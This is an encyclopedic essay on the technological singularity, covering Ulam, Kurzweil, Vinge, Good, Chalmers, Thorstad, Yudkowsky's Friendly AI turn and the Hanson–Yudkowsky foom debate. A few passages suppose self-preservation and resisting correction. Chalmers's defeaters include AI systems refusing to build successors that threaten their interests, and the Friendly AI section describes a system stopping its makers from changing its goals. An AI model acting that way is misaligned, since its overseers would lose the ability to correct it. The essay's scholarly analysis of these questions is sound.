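# The technological singularity in AI risk debates and AI timeline forecasts

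## What "singularity" has meant, from von Neumann to Kurzweil

The technological singularity is a supposed turning point at which technical progress, especially in machine intelligence, goes beyond what people can predict or control. The name comes from mathematics, where a singularity is a point where a function breaks down, usually because its value goes to infinity. Mathematicians and science-fiction writers applied the word to human history in the second half of the twentieth century.

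By 2026, most researchers who study the risks of advanced AI had stopped using the word "singularity", but that year the heads of leading AI companies used it to describe something already under way. Earlier writers had used the word in different ways, so whether the executives meant the same thing depends largely on which writer they are compared with. The reference wiki of the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers, introduces the singularity as a term with "a number of different meanings". *Singularity Hypotheses* (Eden, Steinhart and colleagues, 2012) describes it as "an event or phase that will radically change human civilization", which is broad enough to fit the beginning of agriculture too.

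Three other terms are common in this literature. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches humans across most cognitive work. Forecasters define this threshold differently, so a predicted date for AGI means little without the definition used. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive work. Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help build still better ones. This loop need not speed up progress. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, better systems may only maintain the existing pace.

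A timeline is a forecast of when a stated AI capability will arrive. Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI, and how fast it happens is a separate question from when it begins. For example, someone can believe that AGI is thirty years away and that takeoff will then last a week.

### A conversation with von Neumann

The worry predates the word "singularity." Sandberg (2011), in *Models of a Singularity (extended abstract)*, finds machine reasoning that outpaces human reasoning in Samuel Butler's 1872 novel *Erewhon*. The usual histories trace the first use of the word to an obituary.

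John von Neumann, a mathematician who created much of game theory and worked on early electronic computers, died in February 1957. His friend Stanisław Ulam, also a mathematician, recalled a conversation with him in *John von Neumann* (Ulam, 1958), a memorial article for the American Mathematical Society. They had discussed the "ever accelerating progress of technology" and changes in the way people live, which seemed to be heading for "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on in their familiar form.

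People have based a great deal on that one sentence. Ulam gave no date for the conversation and did not say clearly which of the two men chose the word. The sentence contains nothing about thinking machines, although Ulam described von Neumann's work on computing and automata at length elsewhere in the same article. It is also a recollection, and in a letter to Robert Oppenheimer, Ulam (1957) described the first draft as "written in haste" and still uncorrected, though he expected to have time for changes.

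The adjective "essential" may matter more than later writers have noticed. Near a pole, the simplest kind of singularity, a function grows without limit, but near an essential singularity it comes arbitrarily close to every possible value, so no trend leads into the point. On the next page of the obituary, Ulam compared von Neumann's way of forecasting political events to "a sort of analytic continuation", the technique mathematicians use to extend a function beyond the region where they already know it. Analytic continuation cannot carry a function into an essential singularity. If the two mathematicians had the technical meaning in mind, they were talking about a failure of forecasting much more than about infinite progress, though the phrase may have been only a figure of speech.

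### Accelerating change: Kurzweil's law

Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor who worked on speech recognition, took the other half of Ulam's sentence, the half about acceleration, and made a law of it. (He also read more into it than Ulam wrote. In his 2005 book he credits von Neumann with the idea that progress is exponential, where the obituary has only "accelerating".)

Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, argues that evolution, first biological and then technological, speeds up because each stage uses the better tools created by the last, as engineers use today's computers to design tomorrow's. Progress also speeds up because people invest more in a technology as it becomes cheaper and more useful. Progress in any particular technique follows an S-shaped curve and eventually levels off, but then another technique takes over. He counts integrated circuits as the fifth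 such technique in computing, after electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and single transistors. He plotted the speed per thousand dollars of 49 machines from across the twentieth century and found that the doubling time shrank from three years before 1950 to two years between 1950 and 1966, and to about one year by the time he wrote.

His mathematical model is short. Let V be computing power per unit of cost and W the world's knowledge of how to build computers. Kurzweil assumes that V is proportional to W, and that knowledge accumulates at a rate proportional to V. Together these give

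dW/dt = aW,

which is ordinary exponential growth. He then lets spending on computation grow exponentially too, at a rate g from a starting level N₀, and the equation becomes

dW/dt = aN₀e^(gt)W, with the solution W(t) = W(0) · exp[(aN₀/g)(e^(gt) − 1)].

There is now an exponential inside the exponent, which is what Kurzweil means by "double exponential" growth. (The formula he prints at this step has an exponent that grows only with the square of time. It looks like a slip, since the curve that he fits to the data is a true double exponential.)

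However steep the curve gets, W is finite at every date. Kurzweil grants in the 2001 essay that mathematically there is "no discontinuity, no rupture", and he repeats in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) that growth rates will still be finite, though so extreme that they appear to tear the fabric of history. The rupture is how this growth looks to an onlooker with an unenhanced human brain. Kurzweil's Singularity has no single breaking point, since he defines it as a future period of change so fast and deep that "human life will be irreversibly transformed".

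His best-known figures come from a simpler rule, that the overall rate of progress doubles every decade. He says that a century of progress at the 2001 rate will therefore take only 25 years, and that the whole twenty-first century will bring about 20,000 years' worth. These figures fit a calculation that applies the rate reached at the end of each decade to the whole decade: 20 years of progress in the first decade, 40 in the second, and half of 80 in the next five years. If the rate rises smoothly instead, the century of progress takes about 30 years, and the twenty-first century brings about 15,000 years' worth. The difference is minor, but it shows how rough these numbers are. They also depend on measuring "progress" as a single quantity, which is much harder than measuring calculations per dollar.

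An exponential curve doesn't single out a year by itself. Its "knee", where Kurzweil says growth becomes noticeable and then explosive, moves when the scale of the chart changes. Getting a date from the curve requires a separate threshold, and Kurzweil uses the computing capacity of the human brain, which he puts at 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second (100 billion neurons, times 1,000 connections per neuron, times 200 calculations a second per connection). In the 2001 essay, he expected a thousand dollars to buy that much computing around 2023, and the equivalent of all human brains together around 2049.

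Kurzweil worried little about errors in his estimate of the brain's computing power, which was reasonable on his own assumptions. If computing power doubles every year, an estimate that is a thousand times too low delays the forecast by only about ten years. His argument is weaker on software. He acknowledged that hardware was necessary but not sufficient, and none of the curves in the essay shows when anyone will know what to run on it. His preferred answer was to scan the brain in detail, eventually with robots the size of blood cells, and copy its design. He also mentioned training large neural networks to read the world's documents, which is much closer to what happened.

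According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), Kurzweil has repeatedly given 2029 as the year by which an AI will be able to "do everything that any human being can do". This is a forecast of AGI under a very demanding definition. He puts the Singularity at 2045, when he expects people to have multiplied their effective intelligence a billionfold by merging with machines. The merger sets him apart from most other writers here, because in his version humanity itself accelerates and nobody has to be left behind.

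An obvious objection is that exponential growth cannot continue indefinitely. Anders Sandberg (2009) notes in *An overview of models of technological singularity* that even a civilisation expanding through space at the speed of light reaches a volume that grows only with the cube of time, so growth that depends on material resources must eventually slow to roughly that rate. He adds that knowledge may be less constrained. Kurzweil accepts that matter and energy limit computation, but his models put those limits a couple of centuries away. If he is right, the objection does not affect his predicted dates, though it does count against treating the law as permanent.

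### The prediction horizon: Vinge's essay

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, gave the word its modern use. The philosopher David Chalmers (2016), in *The Singularity*, traces the term to an opinion article that Vinge published in 1983, and its wider circulation to an essay from 1993. Vinge wrote that essay for a NASA-sponsored symposium held in March of that year.

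Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, claims that within thirty years people will have the means to create superhuman intelligence, and that the human era will end shortly afterwards. AI enthusiasts had been making predictions with the same thirty-year horizon for three decades, so he gives specific dates, adding that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence were created before 2005 or after 2030. He based this window largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used similar reasoning in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), which compared estimates of the brain's processing power with the expected growth of hardware and made a case for superhuman AI within the first third of the twenty-first century.

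Vinge treats AI as only one possible route to the Singularity. A single computer might "wake up", but so might a large network together with its users. Links between people and computers might become so close that the users themselves count as superhuman, or biologists might find ways to improve the human brain directly. He devotes much of the essay to these other routes, which he calls intelligence amplification, and suggests that the internet might bring on the Singularity first. He had hoped these routes would be safer than AI, but by the end of the essay he was no longer sure.

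Vinge argues by comparison with evolution that superhuman intelligence would put an end to prediction. Animals adapt only about as fast as natural selection works, while humans can try things out in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. A mind that ran such simulations much faster still would be as far beyond humans as humans are beyond animals, and the Singularity would be "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He thought science-fiction writers had felt this first, because their work depends on extrapolation and more and more of them were running into "an opaque wall across the future".

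Vinge distinguishes "weak superhumanity", a human-like mind running very fast, from "strong superhumanity", which differs in kind. He suggests that a dog's mind running at enormous speed might live through a thousand years of dog life without ever reaching a human insight. The unpredictability he describes comes mainly from strong superhumanity, since speed alone would not produce it. He admits that he has "only analogies" for what comes next, and his argument rests mostly on them. Later in the essay he nonetheless makes some predictions, describing minds that will copy and merge parts of themselves and communicate at bandwidths far beyond speech.

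Vinge also described what would happen if the singularity never came. If nobody could automate complex design work, hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s. Nothing would ever "wake up," though there would be very powerful machines and perhaps a golden age.

Vinge's essay, though influential, does not settle on one meaning. He writes that for him "the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity", but some pages later he says the essence is the "intellectual runaway". A superhuman mind and a runaway are different, and one could come without the other.

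### The intelligence explosion, and how the senses come apart

The idea of runaway machine self-improvement dates to 1965, when the British mathematician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human. He reasoned that, since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better ones and set off an "intelligence explosion". The term now means a dramatic speed-up of AI progress caused by AI systems improving AI, with years of advances compressed into months or less.

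By the 2000s people were using "singularity" for all of these ideas. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), an early writer on AI risk, tried to separate the meanings in a short essay on the blog of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which supported his work. He sorts the discussion into three schools and gives each a modest core claim and a strong one.

- Accelerating change (Kurzweil). The core claim is that technological change feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change lies ahead. The strong claim is that change follows smooth curves, so that forecasters can date the arrival of new technologies fairly precisely.
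- Event horizon (Vinge), the sense that Sandberg calls a prediction horizon. The core claim is that minds smarter than ours will make the future stranger than most science fiction. The strong claim is that the future after that point is absolutely unpredictable.
- Intelligence explosion (Good, and Yudkowsky himself). The core claim is that minds which can improve minds close a feedback loop. The strong claim is that the loop runs away like a nuclear chain reaction, each improvement triggering on average more than one further improvement of similar size, until superintelligence arrives.

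Yudkowsky observes that the core claims support one another, while the strong claims tend to contradict one another. For example, a forecaster might describe the year 2099 by extending the historical curve of computer hardware past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. If the strong event-horizon claim is true, nobody can make that prediction. The forecast also assumes that progress keeps its old pace, which is false if the strong explosion claim is true. A writer therefore cannot coherently accept the strong versions of Kurzweil's confidence about dates, Vinge's limit on prediction and Good's runaway growth in intelligence all at once.

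Sandberg's survey finds nine definitions in the literature and names supporters for nearly all of them. Besides the three above, they include the mere emergence of superintelligence, a shift to a new form of social or biological organisation, and a crisis brought on by growing complexity. Another is the inflexion point, where growth stops accelerating and begins to slow down, which is close to the reverse of popular usage. Sandberg also lists literal infinite progress in finite time, which he says few people, if any, think plausible. He agrees that accelerating change, the prediction horizon and the intelligence explosion are the main groups. He also reports that the confusion over definitions had already led some critics to want the term dropped.

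Yudkowsky calls his schools "logically distinct", and a simple hypothetical case supports him. Suppose that technology improves by a constant 3% a year. Each year adds more than the one before, so this is accelerating change on Sandberg's definition, which includes plain exponential growth. (Kurzweil's own law goes further, since he thinks that the percentage also rises.) There is no prediction horizon, because a steady trend is easy to forecast. There is also no intelligence explosion, even if AI systems gradually take over the research, as long as their work only keeps growth at the same rate. Steady growth may eventually produce machines that surpass people, but what happens after that depends on the machines and can't be inferred from the growth rate.

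A superhuman AI that cannot improve itself could arrive without any prior acceleration. In Sandberg's model, human intelligence stays constant while machine intelligence rises linearly, as a + bt. People notice small differences near their own level much better than differences far below it, so the machines' apparent intelligence behaves more like e^(a+bt). It seems stuck for years and then rises rapidly through the human range. Sandberg quotes Vinge's remark that computers will probably be as smart as humans one day, "but only briefly", which fits the model well.

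An AI that surpasses human intelligence may not improve any further. Chalmers, as reported by Muehlhauser (2012), held that AI will lead to an intelligence explosion if it comes from an "extendible method", one that people or machines can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Someone who copied a brilliant brain neuron by neuron, without understanding why it was brilliant, might have no such method. In that case, there would be superintelligence without an explosion. There might well still be a prediction horizon, if Vinge is right that people cannot foresee what a greater mind will do. Whether Vinge would have called this the Singularity depends on which of his two statements of its essence one uses.

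In the last case, a system improves itself quickly, but people can still predict its effects. Yudkowsky illustrates the strong event-horizon claim with Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat the world champion in 1997. He says that to know where it will move, you would have to play as well as it does. That is true of the moves, but a spectator who cannot guess any of them can still predict who will win. Similarly, people might know what a self-improving system aims at, and which physical limits it will run into, without being able to follow its steps. Kurzweil holds something like this view, since he thinks human powers of abstraction are enough for "meaningful statements" about life after the Singularity.

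More recent work on the intelligence explosion assumes a fair amount of predictability. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* classifies explosions by the feedback loops that would drive them: AI improving software, AI improving chip technology, and AI improving chip production. It estimates that AI will probably take over the software loop first, since training a new model takes much less time than building a factory and so the delays are shortest, and chip production last. Such a forecast makes sense only if at least the early part of an explosion comes before the point where prediction fails. Any plan to make a self-improving system safe also depends on some predictability, because someone who could predict nothing about the system would have no reason to prefer one design to another.

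## The argument for an intelligence explosion

Most arguments for an intelligence explosion go back to three sentences by I. J. Good. Good (1966), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine and wrote that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow. (Many writers date the article to 1965.) Laid out in steps, his reasoning is:

1. Someone builds an ultraintelligent machine, which far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity.
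2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. The machine can therefore design better machines than any human can.
4. Those machines can design better ones in turn, so intelligence explodes and leaves human intelligence far behind.

The machine is by definition a better designer than any human, but the explosion requires a further argument, which Chalmers supplies. The machine can design something better than anything people can design. People designed the machine, so it can design something better than itself. Its successor can do the same, and so can every machine after that.

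Good's argument only shows that each machine will be better than the last. A sequence can rise forever and still stay below a fixed level, as 0.9, 0.99, 0.999 and so on never reaches 1. The argument therefore needs a premise that Good left out, which is that each improvement makes the next one at least as easy. If improvements get harder, the machines may gain less and less, and the last may be only slightly better than the first.

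Several papers from 2026 try to make this premise precise. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes improving a system's performance on tasks from improving its capacity to improve. For example, a model that writes better legal summaries after each update has not necessarily become better at producing updates. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) adds that more computing power speeds up the search for changes, but self-improvement sustains itself only if the system can tell which changes are real improvements and those improvements help it find and check more of them.

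*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) formulates the hidden premise as a threshold. Each advance makes AI more productive at research but also uses up some of the easier discoveries. Self-improvement sustains itself only when the added productivity offsets the added difficulty. The pace of progress does not show whether the threshold has been crossed, because a large enough research effort can produce rapid growth without AI self-improvement.

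### Chalmers's version

Chalmers gave the argument a more careful form in 2010. He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The argument then runs:

1. Before long, there will be AI.
2. Soon after there is AI, there will be AI+.
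3. Soon after there is AI+, there will be AI++.
4. So, before too long, there will be AI++.

A critic writing for the IEET, a technology-ethics institute, complained that Chalmers refused to define these three terms in a talk. His paper does define them, although its comparison with a mouse is hard to turn into a measurement.

Chalmers kept the time qualifiers loose so that cautious readers could accept his conclusion. "Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, although he thought years would be reasonable for the later steps. In 2010 he forecast that human-level AI was more likely than not before 2100, but said he would be surprised to see it within three decades.

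Every line of the argument also carries the rider "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using an ability they have to create other intelligent systems. Chalmers divides defeaters into two kinds:

- Situational defeaters are unfavourable circumstances, such as a nuclear war or a shortage of energy or money.
- Motivational defeaters are reasons not to go ahead. People may not want to build AI+, or governments may prevent it. AI+ systems might also decline to build successors, either because their designers made them that way or because they see successors as a threat to their own interests.

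He considers motivational defeaters the most likely. The exception for defeaters makes the argument harder to refute, because a successful worldwide ban on advanced AI would not disprove it. It also makes the conclusion less useful as a forecast, because the conclusion describes what intelligent systems could do if nothing stopped them.

Chalmers supports the claim that there will be AI by arguing that the brain appears to be a machine, which people should eventually be able to emulate. He adds that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to produce it faster. J. R. Lucas and Roger Penrose argued that human thought goes beyond what any computer can do. Chalmers replies that an artificial system need not be an ordinary computer and could use whatever physical processes the brain uses. John Searle argued that an emulated brain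 might have no mind, but Chalmers replies that the argument requires only intelligent behaviour. The emulation argument could fail if nonphysical processes play a part in human thinking. Chalmers sees little evidence for such processes but does not rule them out.

In Chalmers's argument, the step from AI to AI+ relies on the idea of an extendible method, meaning one that is easy to improve. One possible objection is that humans are already at or near the upper limit of intelligence, but Chalmers finds this implausible because it would be a strange coincidence if evolution had recently reached that limit.

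The step from AI+ to AI++ depends on Good's hidden premise. Chalmers's version, which he calls the proportionality thesis, is that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If a machine is 10% more intelligent than its designer, the best machine it can design is at least 10% more intelligent than the best its designer could manage. He notes that the thesis only has to hold for one kind of system, and only for as many rounds of design as it takes to reach superintelligence.

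### An example with numbers

Suppose a system scores 100 on some scale of intelligence and builds a successor that scores 10% higher. The successor builds the next system, and so on. The long-run outcome depends on how the percentage gain changes from one system to the next.

| Gain in each round | Score after 10 rounds | In the long run |
|---|---|---|
| Halves: 10%, 5%, 2.5%, ... | 121 | Never passes about 121.4 |
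| Shrinks slowly: 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5%, ... (10% divided by the number of the round) | 133 | No limit, but takes about 620 rounds to double |
| Stays at 10% | 259 | No limit; a thousandfold after 73 rounds |
| Doubles: 10%, 20%, 40%, ... | About 515 million | No limit; a thousandfold after 8 rounds |

Chalmers himself uses the halving case to illustrate how the proportionality thesis might fail. Every machine is better than its designer, as Good said, yet the total gain is little more than 21%.

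The score has a ceiling if the percentage gains over all future rounds add up to a finite total, and otherwise it grows without limit. The total is 20% in the halving case but infinite in the slowly shrinking case, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + ... eventually passes every number. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) makes the same point about absolute gains: a system that adds one unit in its first round, half a unit in its second and a third in its third will eventually pass any level.

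So growth without limit does not strictly require the hidden premise, but such growth may be much too slow to be an explosion. In the slowly shrinking case, the score takes about six billion rounds to reach ten times its starting value. A ceiling can also be high enough to matter. If the gain starts at 100% and halves each round, the score levels off at about 477, and whether that counts as superintelligence depends on the scale. How far a system gets before its gains become small therefore matters more than whether they shrink at all.

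The numbers also depend on how one measures intelligence. Repeated 10% gains on one scale become equal additions on a logarithmic scale, so the proportionality thesis can be true on one scale and false on another. Chalmers accepts this and restricts the argument to scales that fit ordinary judgements of intelligence well enough for the conclusion to keep its apparent meaning. This restriction is reasonable, but ordinary judgement is little help in measuring machines far above the human range.

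### Whether intelligence is one quantity

A more basic objection is that no such scale exists. In 2019, the AI researcher François Chollet proposed a definition of intelligence that *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) summarises as how efficiently a system acquires new skills over a stated range of tasks, given its prior knowledge, its experience and how hard it is to generalise. On this definition, intelligence is measurable, but a score for one range of tasks need not apply to another. It is then unclear what it would mean for a machine to be a thousand times more intelligent than a person in general.

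Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), all members of a Google research team, go further in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*. They think the picture of one titanic mind that improves itself is "almost certainly wrong". They describe intelligence as having many dimensions and arising from relations between minds, and in their account human intelligence is already collective. Language let people accumulate knowledge across generations, and writing and bureaucracy built it into institutions. A Sumerian scribe who kept the grain accounts did not understand what the accounting system did for the economy, so the system was in that respect more intelligent than he was. They think AI will continue this history, and they expect the next intelligence explosion to be plural and social, with billions of people working alongside even more AI agents.

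Their main evidence from AI is their earlier study of the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B. These models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the study found that the text often resembles a debate between different points of view. When the researchers amplified the conversational style, accuracy on hard problems improved. Training that rewarded only correct answers also made models more conversational. These results are better evidence about how models reason than for the larger claim, because a model that argues with itself is still a single system that its developers can copy and improve as a unit.

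Chalmers had anticipated the objection and rebuilt his argument without the word "intelligence". The new version assumes that people can create systems with more of some capacity G, such as programming ability, than they have themselves, and that an increase in G brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to create systems with still more G. It also assumes that a capacity H that people care about, such as the ability to do science, rises at least somewhat when G rises enough. If these assumptions hold, G increases explosively, and H rises too.

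This reply answers the claim that the argument makes no sense without a single scale. It also answers much of what Evans and colleagues write, because a society of agents that can organise better societies of agents could have the capacity G as easily as one machine could. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report from Google DeepMind, lists large collectives of agents and recursive improvement as two routes to superintelligence that could operate at the same time. But the reply turns what looked like a question of definition into a factual question about how strongly G correlates with other abilities. Chalmers himself calls this an open question, and programming ability might explode while scientific judgement improves only a little.

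### Harder ideas and bottlenecks

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, is willing to grant that general intelligence exists and that machines may approach the human level, but he questions the growth predicted to follow. He takes the singularity hypothesis to claim that machine intelligence will grow at an accelerating rate until it is several orders of magnitude above the human average. He argues that such a strong claim needs strong evidence, and he gives several reasons to doubt it.

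Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks. The easy fish go first, and each later catch takes longer. The number of drugs that American regulators approved per billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, fell from over forty in the 1950s to less than one in the 2000s. Research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, and the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years because the industry spent far more on research. Thorstad adds that replacing human researchers with machines would not solve this, because the problems themselves get harder.

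He also points to bottlenecks. If a tenth of the time a process takes goes to steps that nobody can speed up, the whole process can get only ten times faster, even if everything else becomes instantaneous. Improving AI hardware involves mining, generating power and building factories, and any one of these could hold back the rest. Physical limits will eventually matter too, since transistors are already only about ten times as wide as an atom.

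His last argument is that large increases in computing power bring much smaller gains in performance. The number of transistors in the best circuits grew about 33 million times between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction, exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in performance. This evidence is weaker than it looks, at least for the games. Chess and Go ratings are roughly logarithmic, with each additional 400 points multiplying a player's expected odds of winning by about ten, so a linear gain in rating is an exponential gain in those odds. This objection therefore has the same measurement problem as Chalmers's argument.

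Chalmers responds to the objection from diminishing returns by suggesting that even a 10% increase in intelligence is likely to produce breakthroughs, and so a still larger increase in the next generation. His example is Alan Turing, whose design abilities were only somewhat greater than an average person's but who helped produce the computer, which an average person would not have done. Thorstad answers that this is a single observation from the earliest years of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. He seems clearly right that it cannot show that returns will stay high through a long series of improvements.

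Falling research productivity does not rule out acceleration. Even if each new idea takes twice as much work as the last, progress speeds up if the supply of AI researchers grows faster than the work required. Ord shows that runaway growth is possible even in a standard economic model that assumes ideas get harder to find, provided that better AI also means more AI labour. Thorstad acknowledges that many arguments for an explosion include diminishing returns, but he argues that the obstacles add up and that nobody has shown the feedback to be strong enough to overcome them.

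Kirk-Giannini and Davidson replied to him and other critics in *Rebooting the Singularity* (2025). The paper separates a strong version of the hypothesis from a weak one and argues that the weak version is much easier to defend but nearly as worrying for AI safety. It also defends the strong version, using a mathematical model and data on progress in machine learning. When they shared a draft online, one commenter objected to the assumption that doubling computing power doubles research labour, arguing that identical copies of an AI would share the same blind spots. Kirk-Giannini and Davidson replied with the example of copying Ava, a talented engineer. Her copies could retrain and develop their own ideas, they argued, whereas a company that keeps hiring people has to settle for less and less talented ones. The commenter accepted that a few copies would help but thought a company of thousands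 of Avas would be a "groupthink factory". A thought experiment can't settle this disagreement, and the answer may well depend on how many copies there are.

The two sides are closer than the titles of their papers suggest. The abstract of a talk, *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, calls the most extreme scenarios highly improbable but says that self-improvement could credibly change AI capabilities quickly enough to matter for safety. Genewein and colleagues, citing Thorstad, call sustained runaway growth a strong assumption. They expect growth to flatten into an S-shaped curve eventually, but say that nobody knows where. If it flattens only after AI has far surpassed human researchers, Thorstad could be right about the shape of the curve and the explosion could still be very large.

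### Intelligence and the ability to design it

Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine includes machine design, so any machine that meets it is a skilled designer. A machine could surpass people at most intellectual work without meeting that definition. Thorstad observes that many of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was but much less able to design intelligent systems. Chalmers's example therefore shows, at most, that a difference in design ability led to a difference in the machines people designed, not that more intelligence brings more design ability.

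The obvious fix is to let G be design ability itself, which Chalmers's reformulated argument allows. Thorstad thinks the Turing example still fails, because it is not obvious that Turing's machines could design anything, or that the gap between Turing and an average person was small.

That makes the example useless as evidence, but better evidence now exists that machines can take part in design. Ord lists cases in which AI systems found faster ways to multiply matrices, helped write code for new AI systems and ran experiments to improve them. These cases show that machines have some design ability, but they are much weaker evidence that this ability grows in proportion from one generation to the next, as the argument requires.

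Choosing design ability as G also has a drawback, because a system that is excellent at designing AI might be mediocre at everything else. Chalmers replies that such a system could still build others with the abilities it lacks. This seems plausible for abilities that designers know how to test, such as proving theorems, but less convincing for abilities like political judgement, where even people struggle to recognise an improvement.

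### What the argument leaves open

Good's argument does not include a date for the intelligence explosion. Chalmers reports that Good expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000 and that Yudkowsky, in 1996, predicted a singularity by 2021. Both forecasts failed, but this does not count against the argument, because they also depended on assumptions about when the first ultraintelligent machine would arrive.

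The argument also doesn't establish how fast improvement would happen. With a steady gain of 10% per round, a thousandfold increase takes 73 rounds, which is 73 years if each round takes a year and less than a year and a half if each takes a week. Ord treats the length of a round as a separate quantity for this reason. In a later reply to commentators, Chalmers defines a singularity as a "rapid increase" to superintelligence, but his numbered argument allows decades for each step after human-level AI. To make the steps faster, he adds the assumption that AI+ will run on hardware much faster than the human brain. Without an assumption of this kind, superintelligence could arrive through slow, steady improvement, with no explosion in the usual sense.

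Finally, the argument does not establish what goals the machines would have. *The singularity overview and framework* (2012), a blog post that divides the subject into theses, lists the explosion and the machines' unfriendliness separately. Thorstad likewise notes that the best-known argument for catastrophe from AI needs extra premises about the goals of artificial agents. Good was hopeful, and opened his article by claiming that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. But his famous sentence calling such a machine "the last invention that man need ever make" includes a condition that people often leave out. The machine must be "docile enough" to tell people how to keep it under control, as a book extract on Bookmate includes, and the argument gives no reason to expect that it will be.

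## How AI risk researchers took up the singularity and then dropped the word

Good's hopes depended on a docile machine, and around 2000 a small group of people began working on how to make one. Their original aim had been to bring about the singularity as soon as possible.

### From hastening the singularity to Friendly AI

The group came out of the Extropian movement, a circle of futurists in the 1990s who hoped technology would free people from ageing and other limits of the human body and mind. In 1991 one of them, Mark Potts, coined the word "Singularitarian" for someone who believes in a singularity. The word soon came to mean an activist, and Yudkowsky adopted that meaning in *The Singularitarian Principles* (2000), where he described the Singularity as a secular, non-mystical event that is possible, would benefit the world, and requires people to work towards it.

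That last condition separates him from Kurzweil, whose curve keeps rising whatever any one person does. Activism makes sense only if people's choices can affect the date or the outcome. The intelligence explosion meets that requirement better than accelerating change does, because a single project might set it off.

Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000, according to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. Yudkowsky at first expected superintelligence to be benevolent, so he saw every year of delay as a loss. Within eight months he had begun to worry that high intelligence would not automatically bring benevolence. If it doesn't, a superintelligence will be extremely good at pursuing whatever goals it has, and hurrying its arrival could be a disaster. He turned from how to build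 powerful AI to how to build what he called Friendly AI, meaning AI whose goals are good for people.

### What the explosion added to the worry about goals

Engineers routinely build faulty machines, notice the faults and repair them. Bad goals in an AI seemed more urgent than ordinary faults because researchers expected the machine to improve itself very quickly.

One effect was to make the research seem urgent. If an AI goes from below human ability to far above it in a few days, nobody will have time in those days to work out what its goals should be. The research has to be finished before the explosion starts, and since nobody knows when that will be, it has to begin early. Speed also seemed to leave only one chance to get the goals right. If the makers got them wrong, they would want to change them, but a system that had become more capable than its makers would have a reason to stop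 them and perhaps the ability to do so.

The explosion also seemed to give the first system a decisive lead. Suppose two projects are six months apart and follow the same path. If their systems double in ability every year, the leader is about 1.4 times as capable as its rival. If ability doubles every week, the same six months make the leader 67 million times as capable. A small head start could then decide who controls the future, if the rival can't steal or copy the leader's advances.

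This lead was partly a source of hope. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, points out that a single actor with complete control of the process could do everything right without lobbying governments. Slower change makes it more important to influence government and company policy and less important to settle every technical detail beforehand. That probably helps explain why a small non-profit with little political influence thought its technical research could be so important.

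### The Hanson–Yudkowsky debate

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, agreed that machines might transform the economy but doubted that one machine could get so far ahead. He and Yudkowsky argued about it on the blog Overcoming Bias in November and December 2008, and again in person in 2011. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects the posts, a transcript of the 2011 debate, and a long summary by Kaj Sotala. "Foom" was their word for an AI improving its own capabilities very quickly.

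In Hanson's model of growth, people use tools to improve other tools. Sometimes the tools in a set improve one another especially fast, but such bursts usually run out, and he counts at most three in human history that substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy. He then imagines a company called UberTool, which asks investors for millions to push a set of tools through such a burst in private. It plans to sell almost nothing until its costs are low enough to "take over the world". Most investors would want extraordinary evidence, and Hanson asks why a self-improving AI deserves less suspicion.

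Hanson's historical example is Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. In 1968, Engelbart's team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, video conferencing and hypertext in a single demonstration. The team was about as good a candidate for UberTool as any in history, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Its tools did not make it radically more productive, even at improving those tools. Hanson argues that this is because good tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of makers and users.

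Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's tools had not been recursive enough. Suppose a team makes one of its tools 50% better. If the tool accounts for 5% of the team's performance, the team improves by 2.5%, which may not be enough to find the next improvement. If the tool accounts for half, the team improves by 25%. Engelbart made it easier to copy and paste text, but he couldn't improve the parts of the brain that come up with good sentences. His team also depended on the outside world for most of its technology. A group that creates only 1% of the progress it uses gains 0.5% from becoming 50% more productive.

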